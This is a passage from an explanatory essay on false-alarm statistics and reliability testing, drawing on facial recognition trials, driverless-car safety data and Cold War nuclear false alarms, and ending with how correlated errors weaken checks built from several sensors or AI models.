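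A false positive rate that sounds low can therefore be far too high. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, advises that no more than 0.1% of people passing the cameras should cause a false alert in most scenarios. At exactly 0.1%, the Western Australian trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts, and only 17% of all alerts would have been correct. An early London deployment at Oxford Circus would have met the standard, with a false positive rate of 0.08%. The system scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight matches, seven of them false, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*.

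Base rates are even lower when police look for unknown offenders instead of people on a list. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over* describes software that searches number-plate records for "suspicious" travel patterns. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union predicts that it will flag far more innocent people than wrongdoers. The arithmetic makes his prediction plausible, though it is not a measurement. Suppose 10 drivers in 100,000 are smuggling drugs, and the software flags nine of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent drivers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged drivers would be a smuggler.

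### Larger databases

A facial recognition system compares each face with every photograph on its list, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If one comparison with a stranger produces a false match with probability q, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of N photographs is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ N × q

The approximation holds while N × q is small. London's watchlists contained roughly 18,000 people, so scanning 4.65 million faces involved about 84 billion comparisons. The 17 false alerts amount to about one per 5 billion comparisons. A list 1,000 times as long, with 18 million people, would produce about 17,000 false alerts from the same crowds. The British government has promised to consider giving police access to passport and driving-licence photographs, which would make searches on that scale possible.

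Real comparisons aren't fully independent. A man who resembles one person on the list may resemble several others, in which case the chance of a false alert grows more slowly than N. This may be one reason the College of Policing considers crowd size a greater influence on the number of false alerts than watchlist size.

A longer list lowers the predictive value when police add people who are unlikely to pass the cameras, since they bring new chances of a false match and hardly any correct ones. If the added people pass the cameras as often as those already on the list, correct and false alerts increase together, and the predictive value need not fall. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) describes a case consistent with this. Essex Police used lists totalling 1,322 people and got 61 alerts, one of them false. An executive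 at Corsight, the software supplier, attributed part of the accuracy to choosing suspects from the area.

At the other extreme, South Wales Police used a database of 500,000 images at events including a football final in 2017. Of 2,685 alerts, 2,451 were false, according to The Verge Today's *South Wales police automated facial recognition false positives privacy security*. The database's size may not have been the only cause, because the software was also older.

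The problem is worse when investigators have one photograph of an unknown suspect and search a database for a match. At most one person in the database is the suspect, so every other record can only produce a false match. If q is one in a million, a search of 10 million records returns about ten strangers, plus the suspect if he is in the database. Showing only the closest match doesn't solve this, because the more strangers a database contains, the more closely the most similar one is likely to resemble the suspect.

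### When an alarm justifies action

A low predictive value doesn't mean that people should ignore an alarm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and ignoring the alarm has an average cost of p × C_M. Acting is therefore better if:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a school scans 180,000 bags a year with a gun detector that has a false positive rate of one in 10,000. The detector produces 18 false alarms a year. If a pupil brings in a gun once every two years on average and the detector catches 90% of guns, it also produces 0.45 real alarms a year, so an alarm has a 2.4% chance of being real.

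If a needless bag search counts as a harm of 1 and ignoring a real gun as a harm of 1,000, staff should search when the probability of a gun is above 1 / 1,001, or 0.1%. An alarm meets that cut-off even when 97 or 98 alarms in a hundred are false. Sending in armed officers with their weapons drawn could get an innocent pupil killed. If that risk raises the harm of a false alarm to 200, the cut-off becomes 200 / 1,200, or 16.7%, and the alarm alone doesn't justify sending them. Finding a gun in the search would raise the probability well above that cut-off.

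Police have often kept C_F low. In the year to September 2025, London's cameras produced ten false alerts from more than three million faces, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But City AM reports that in 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, a Londoner whom the system had misidentified, for about 30 minutes. A false alert can also lead to a wrongful arrest, for which C_F is far higher.

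The rule gives a very different answer for a nuclear launch. If launching at a country that hasn't attacked is as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the cut-off is 50%. If it is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. An alarm from the imagined warning system has a 0.19% chance of being real, so launching on it would make sense only if failing to respond to a real attack were more than 531 times as bad as launching by mistake. For an alarm to have a 91% chance of being real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 2 in 10 billion.

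C_M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Searching a bag can stop a shooting, so the harm of a shooting counts, and it justifies a search even at a probability of 0.1%. A real attack could destroy a country, but that destruction doesn't belong in C_M, because retaliation can't stop missiles that are already in the air. Part of the attacked country's forces might also survive, for example on submarines, and could respond later. Launching on warning therefore mainly prevents the loss of weapons and commanders that might not survive the attack.

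A defender of rapid launch could reply that an enemy is less likely to attack a country that might launch at once. Such a policy could lower the base rate of attacks, but it doesn't make any particular alarm more likely to be real, and its effects have to be weighed against every false alarm that occurs while it is in force.

### Raising the threshold

To see how many attacks the warning system would miss at higher thresholds, suppose its scores for harmless readings and for attacks form two bell curves of equal width. The first row below shows the original system, and each later row raises the threshold enough to cut false alarms by a factor of ten.

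| False positive rate | Average time between false alarms | Attacks missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 years | 1% | 0.19% |
| 1 in 10 million | 19 years | 3% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 190 years | 7% | 15% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,900 years | 14% | 62% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 19,000 years | 24% | 94% |

The best row depends on how the harm of a missed attack compares with the harm of a false response. Suppose the system triggers the response automatically. If the two errors are equally bad, the last row has the lowest average harm of the five. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad, the third row has the lowest, although 85% of its alarms are false. Even then, the original threshold causes about seven times as much harm as the third row. Giving more weight to missed attacks therefore lowers the best threshold, but in this example it doesn't justify a false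 alarm every two years.

Corsight's president, Rob Watts, similarly said that a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants facial recognition alerts only when the system is very certain, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at any relevant footage, even if the software were only 90% sure. Looking at footage takes little effort, so a lower threshold makes sense in that case. The Western Australian police describe their threshold as "conservative", which limits false alerts but lets more wanted people pass.

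The table is optimistic because it assumes that very high scores from harmless readings are extremely rare. Suppose a glint of sunlight like the one described earlier occurs once every ten years and sets off an alarm at every threshold in the table. The other false alarms still become rarer with each row, but the predictive value stays below 1% in all five.

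## How much testing a very low false-alarm rate needs

The imagined missile-warning system would need a false positive rate of about 2 in a billion readings for half its alarms to be real. If its builders ran it at one reading a minute and counted the false alarms, they would need about 3,000 years to show that it had reached that rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system processes n harmless readings without raising an alarm. If its false positive rate is f and the readings are independent, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

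(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so:

f ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because a system with a higher error rate would make at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. To show that the error rate is below a given limit, the test therefore has to be long enough that a system at that limit would make three errors on average.

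For the warning system, that means about 1.6 billion error-free readings. One false alarm during the test would raise the requirement from 3/f to about 4.7/f, or 2.5 billion readings. The table shows what shorter tests could establish, again assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year.

| Time without a false alarm | False positive rate is below | Share of alarms that are real is at least |
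|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 175,000 | 0.03% |
| 10 years | 1 in 1.75 million | 0.33% |
| 100 years | 1 in 17.5 million | 3.2% |
| 3,000 years | 1 in 526 million | 50% |
| 30,000 years | 1 in 5.3 billion | 91% |

Running many copies at once shortens the test. A thousand copies would process 1.6 billion readings in three years. But the rule assumes independent readings, and a thousand copies observing the same clouds in the same week more or less repeat one test a thousand times. Even one copy's readings aren't fully independent, since a cloud can reflect sunlight for several minutes.

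A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how a large count can mislead. Waymo runs driverless taxis there, and its software sometimes sends staff a request to confirm what a car should do at a dark traffic light. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. The same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The crossings were all part of one event, so they provide little evidence about how the cars would cope with the next one.

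### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers had worked through this problem for aircraft and nuclear plants decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

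Butler and Finelli also examined whether repairing faults along the way could shorten the testing. In this approach, testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and repeat, then use the trend to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied this to six real programs. For one, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

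In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why testing and repair bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent errors show up first. The remaining faults cause errors less often, so fixing each one helps less. In one command-and-control system, the total running time had to increase almost twelvefold to make the expected time to the next failure 3.6 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the count of error-free trials should start again after each repair.

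Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running for t₀ without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten years without a false alarm, the warning system would have a 50% chance of going another ten without one, and a 9% chance of a false alarm within the next year.

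Engineers also have evidence from outside the test, such as how carefully they designed the system and how their earlier ones performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this evidence is relevant, but they show that it usually adds little confidence. If a team's previous ten systems all met their targets, the chance that the eleventh will do so is only 11/12, even assuming all eleven are alike. Engineers can be confident in an extremely low failure rate after a short test only if they were nearly that confident before it started.

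Some engineers have concluded that demanding such numbers is pointless and that regulators should require good practice instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable system and that hardly anyone has measured how much it helps. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since a few lines of code are much easier to check than an air traffic control network. If nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, they write, society must either openly accept a weaker requirement or not deploy the system. Requirements have still become stricter. The safety system of a planned British nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a target a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell plant about 20 years earlier.

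### What driverless cars have shown

The statistics of rare false alarms also apply to fatal car crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles and 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before their release.

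Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the first of those distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely have been enough. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles for a firm conclusion about deaths.

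The evidence on less rare events is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. Detecting a reduction that large takes far less driving than detecting the 20% reduction Kalra and Paddock assumed. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

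Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. That probably explains only a small part of the gap in accidents, because Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument, which was about proof before release. Waymo collected its driverless miles on public roads, mostly while running a taxi service. It could do that because even a terrible crash harms only a few people and leaves the company able to learn from it.

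The results also apply only to the kind of driving the cars have done. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five areas with little snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

### Readings missing from the test

The rule of three holds only if the test inputs have the same mix as real inputs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

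Omitting even a tiny fraction of readings can invalidate a test. Suppose again that a glint of sunlight sets off the warning system once in ten years, whatever its threshold. That is one reading in 5.3 million, which by itself makes the false positive rate about 100 times too high. A representative test of 1.6 billion readings would include about 300 glints. If the testers leave these out because they never thought of them, the system can pass without a single false alarm.

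A bigger test doesn't fix this if the extra readings come from the same source. A high score also doesn't prove that the test measured the right thing. For example, vision-language models have passed image tests without being given the images.

Harmless readings are plentiful, but there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to build the "attack" class from test launches, space launches and simulations. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, warns that an AI system could fail in a real crisis because it lacks real attack data. The gap affects testing as well as training. Testers would need to see the system catch about 300 attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them. Test launches can show that the sensors detect a rocket,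 but they are weak evidence of how the system would handle hundreds of missiles launched together by an enemy trying to confuse those sensors.

Peacetime readings have a similar gap because most come from quiet days. People are most likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, when exercises, jamming or conventional missile fire may produce readings that are rare at other times.

### Substitutes for real trials

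Simulation gets rid of the waiting. If the warning software needs a tenth of a second per reading, one computer could process 1.6 billion readings in five years, and 100 computers could do it in less than three weeks. Getting that many readings is harder, because sixty years of recordings from one sensor would supply only 2% of them. The testers would have to generate the rest. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up could be trusted.

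Simulation is most useful for rare events that people already understand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about those crashes, but it can't show how often the software would cause new kinds of crashes.

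If all the attacks in a training set are simulated and all the harmless readings are real, a classifier can also learn to recognise the simulator. It would then score almost perfectly on a test set built the same way but might miss a real attack.

Stress tests look for failures under extreme conditions. They work well for a steel beam, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, and regard stress tests mainly as a way to find faults. A classifier that works in thick fog may still fail in thin fog with the sun behind it. One failure, such as a classifier labelling a toy turtle a rifle, can disprove a claim of reliability, but it doesn't show how often such inputs occur in practice. Passing a stress test shows only that the system handled the conditions the testers tried.

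In silent running, the new system receives live readings alongside the existing one, but nobody acts on its alarms. This gives the test realistic inputs, at least for common events. The moon set off the alarm at Thule within five days of the station entering service, so a few weeks of silent running would probably have exposed the fault without alarming anyone. But the test can't go faster than real time. A year without a false alarm shows only that the system averages fewer than about three a year, and there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the year would include the glint.

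A similar trial, of self-driving cars with a trained driver ready to take over, had the same weakness. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles this way between 2009 and 2015. According to Kalra and Paddock, that was too few miles to compare the cars' injury and death rates with those of human drivers.

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It can cover every possible input, which no test can. For the satellite classifier with its single measurement, a proof could show that no brightness reading below 2 gets more than 50% confidence for "launch". Proofs can also expose faults, as with the theorem that many networks become almost certain far from their training data.

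But a proof needs a specification, which somebody has to write. "No alarm for a brightness below 2" is easy to state, whereas "no alarm for sunlight" would need a mathematical description of everything sunlight can do to the sensor. Someone who forgot the moon when planning the tests would presumably leave it out of the specification too. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a more fundamental problem than errors in the proofs, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones however good the proof tools are.

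Monitoring after deployment can find problems that everyone overlooked, but only once they have happened. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove on. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo estimated that all 3,791 of its driving systems had the same flaw. The company restricted where and when its cars could drive on the day of the incident, but it was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

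A fix needs monitoring too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the changes.

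Monitoring also needs complete records. IIHS considers American data on driverless cars too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion, partly because companies must report crashes but not mileage.

Monitoring a missile-warning system helps only if each false alarm stays harmless long enough for engineers to learn from it, as the one at Thule did. Requiring a second source to confirm every alarm makes that more likely. It also lowers the reliability that testing must demonstrate for each source, provided the two don't fail together.

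## Checking an alarm against a second source

Suppose two independent detectors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 readings. Both will raise one on the same reading only once in a million readings. A system that accepts an alarm only when both detectors raise it can therefore be far more reliable than either one, and it is also much easier to test. The imagined missile-warning system needed a false positive rate of about 2 in a billion, which would take 3,000 years to demonstrate. Two independent detectors would together reach that rate if each had a false positive rate of 1 in 23,000. At one reading a minute, 48 days without a false alarm would be enough to demonstrate that rate for each detector.

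A system that requires two detectors to agree before raising an alarm will miss some additional attacks, because it misses any attack that either detector misses. If each catches 99% of attacks, the pair catches about 98%.

### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Let c be the chance that such a cause sets off both detectors on a harmless reading, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each raises a false alarm for reasons of its own. The chance that both raise a false alarm is then:

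P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂

The table uses 1 in 1,000 for both p₁ and p₂.

| Chance of a common cause (c) | Both raise a false alarm | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | the same |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times worse |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times worse |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | about 100 times worse |

In the last row, only about one in eleven of each detector's false alarms has a shared cause, but these account for nearly all the false alarms that both raise together. Even if each detector made a tenth as many independent errors, the joint rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. Adding a third detector exposed to the same cause wouldn't help either.

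Showing that c is small brings back the original testing problem, because engineers would have to run the two detectors side by side for the same 3,000 years. The 48-day test works only if the detectors are independent, and engineers can't establish that from 48 days of readings.

Engineers therefore try to design systems with a low c. Missile warning uses dual phenomenology, which requires two sensors working on different physical principles to agree before anyone believes a warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls it a fundamental feature of the American system. Satellites detect the infrared light from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket motor, but it returns no radar echo.

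Confirmation from a second sensor takes time, however. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the northern radars detect it several minutes after the satellites do. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

### The training tape, 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at its backup in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, senior officers at the three posts immediately held a threat assessment conference, and missile launch crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

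The screens all showed the same thing because they all displayed the output of NORAD's computers, so the match between them was not evidence of an attack. Officers then reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations. Neither source showed any missiles, and the officers cancelled the alert within minutes.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the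 Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

The Soviet Union had made much the same mistake. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East in January 1978. To show how the system worked, the commander ran its computer in training mode without warning his superiors. The computer sent a false report of an attack from China to every higher command centre, and the early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

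Simulated data is a particularly dangerous shared cause of false alarms because it is designed to look like an attack. It also enters the system after the sensors, so using more kinds of sensor doesn't help.

### The faulty chip, 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 also began in NORAD's equipment, but the false attack was much less convincing. The times below come from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction based on declassified documents.

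| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | The command orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| About 2:29 | The screen clears and the crews shut down their engines |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
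| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

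The episode lasted 33 minutes, although Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every command post had recognised the data as wrong within minutes. They could tell because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as to the NORAD computers that produced the processed display.

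Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos.

On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack returned. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. The official explanation may be incomplete. Stray twos don't account for the 9,000 missiles that one post's screen had briefly shown on 28 May, or for the six missiles on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. The defence secretary also told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again.

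NORAD stopped testing its lines with attack messages and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously couldn't see. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting bomber crews.

Shared equipment rarely failed, but its failures were serious. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America. NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment produced false information only two or three times a year, but these faults led to two of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for the period. The other two followed real events, the fall of a rocket body and a Soviet missile exercise.

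In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a 3 a.m. telephone call to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better because the 1979 alarm happened later in the morning.

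### Sunlight on the clouds, 1983

Soon after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. This time a sensor had detected something real, but the software misclassified it.

Oko's designers had chosen an unusual orbit partly to prevent such errors. According to Podvig's earlier history of the system, each satellite's distance from the Earth ranged from about 600 km to about 39,700 km. From the far end of its orbit, high above the northern hemisphere, it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the Earth. A rising missile then appeared against black space, while sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbed much of it. Each satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at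 least four.

The angle also suited the available technology. The sensors couldn't pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, and a stationary satellite looking straight down on the United States would have been out of sight of Soviet ground stations.

Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). When the alarm sounded, the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment, which can occur near the autumn equinox, high clouds could act as mirrors and send the light straight into the sensor. The clouds were also above much of the air that would otherwise have dimmed the light. The satellite's grazing view had been chosen to suppress sunlight, but in this alignment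 it made the sunlight much brighter. Forden, Podvig and Postol call the cloud explanation a guess, but it fits the official inquiry's reported finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

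He also doubted the alarm because a surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in a tense year, and he thought a real one would involve far more than five missiles. He distrusted the new satellites too. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that he spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software, and that the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

The visual picture was a useful check, but it came from the same satellites. Ground radar was more independent, and Physics Today reports that it showed nothing unusual. But radar could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon. It gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so operators had to wait a long time before radar could show that a satellite alarm was false.

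Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarm was. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches. Podvig considers a catastrophe extremely unlikely. The first alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Until then, leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig's account is more persuasive because it follows the procedure step by step, though he warns that Soviet records are fragmentary. Petrov's judgement is no less sound if Podvig is right, since Petrov could not have known how his superiors would respond.

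From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept a satellite in a stationary position over the Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields with the same sensors and at a similar grazing angle, but from another direction. A cloud that reflected sunlight into one satellite would not reflect it into the other. The second view therefore protected against false alarms from reflected sunlight, but not against any faults in the shared sensor design or software.

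### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than any rocket launched there before and flew towards the North Pole, reaching a height of about 1,500 km. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk detected it and apparently raised an alarm. According to Forden, the flight resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

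Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The notice would have been a good second source because it did not depend on any sensor. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

Forden argues that the satellites resolved the alarm. Russia still had continuous coverage of the American missile fields, so its leaders could see that no massive attack was under way. He estimates that the alarm, like the one in 1983, probably lasted less than ten minutes. But the satellites were poorly suited to checking this alarm. Podvig's history of Oko explains that the designers had deliberately left submarine launches outside the system's scope. The satellites could show that no land-based missiles were following, but the lack of a detected launch was little evidence against a single missile from the Norwegian Sea, because a second source can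 refute an alarm only if it would have detected the threat.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for consulting military leaders and authorising the preliminary command, but Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after.

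In these four alarms, satellites and radar never both indicated an attack. Neither did in 1979 or 1980, only the satellites did in 1983, and only the radar did in 1995. This supports dual phenomenology, but four cases are too few to show that joint failures are rare. Even if both kinds of sensor gave false warnings in half of all such alarms, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of finding no joint failures among four.

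### Do several AI models count as several sources?

A cheaper way to get a second opinion is to give the same data to another program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each ran on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the others were each right more than 99% of the time.

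Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. These shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs. Combining several programs could still reduce errors, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

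AI models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

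These results come from language tests, so they don't give a value of c for a gun detector or a missile-warning system. But image models can share errors too, as when several systems misclassified altered photographs of food as chickens.

Even a modest overlap between two models' false alarms makes the second a much weaker check. If each model raises a false alarm once in 1,000 readings and their errors are independent, they err together once in a million. If the second repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, they err together once in 10,000. An operator can detect an overlap that large by running both models on the same harmless inputs, but showing that the models are nearly independent takes much longer. By the rule of three, showing that the second repeats fewer than one in 1,000 of the first one's false alarms would require 3,000 of those alarms with no repeats. That would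 take about three million readings, and the result would hold only for the kinds of input tested.

Models that read the same sensor receive the same errors in its data. If a camera upload fails, two vision-language models may both describe a picture that neither received. Their descriptions could reveal the problem by disagreeing, as two models did about the tissue on a missing microscope slide. A system that compares only "weapon" or "no weapon" labels would miss such disagreements. A different kind of sensor is usually a better check than a different model, because it can also expose errors in the first sensor's data.

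### Combining the sensors in software

Sensor fusion means using software to combine data from several sensors into one assessment. It can cut false alarms substantially. In the imagined warning system, a satellite alarm raises the odds of an attack to 1 to 531. Suppose a radar catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless reading in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, there are two possible results:

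- If the radar also raises an alarm, the odds rise by a factor of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The probability of an attack is then about 65%.
- If the radar detects nothing when it should have seen the missiles, the odds fall by a factor of about 100, to 1 to 53,000.

Fusion can also detect real threats that each sensor alone would miss, because two faint signals may be significant if they come from the same place at the same time.

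The calculation goes wrong if the software wrongly assumes that the satellite's and radar's errors are independent. Suppose the radar repeats one in ten of the satellite's false alarms. A radar alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9, and the true probability of an attack is 1.8%. The software would still report 65%, because it has counted much of the same evidence twice, and the operator would see only that figure.

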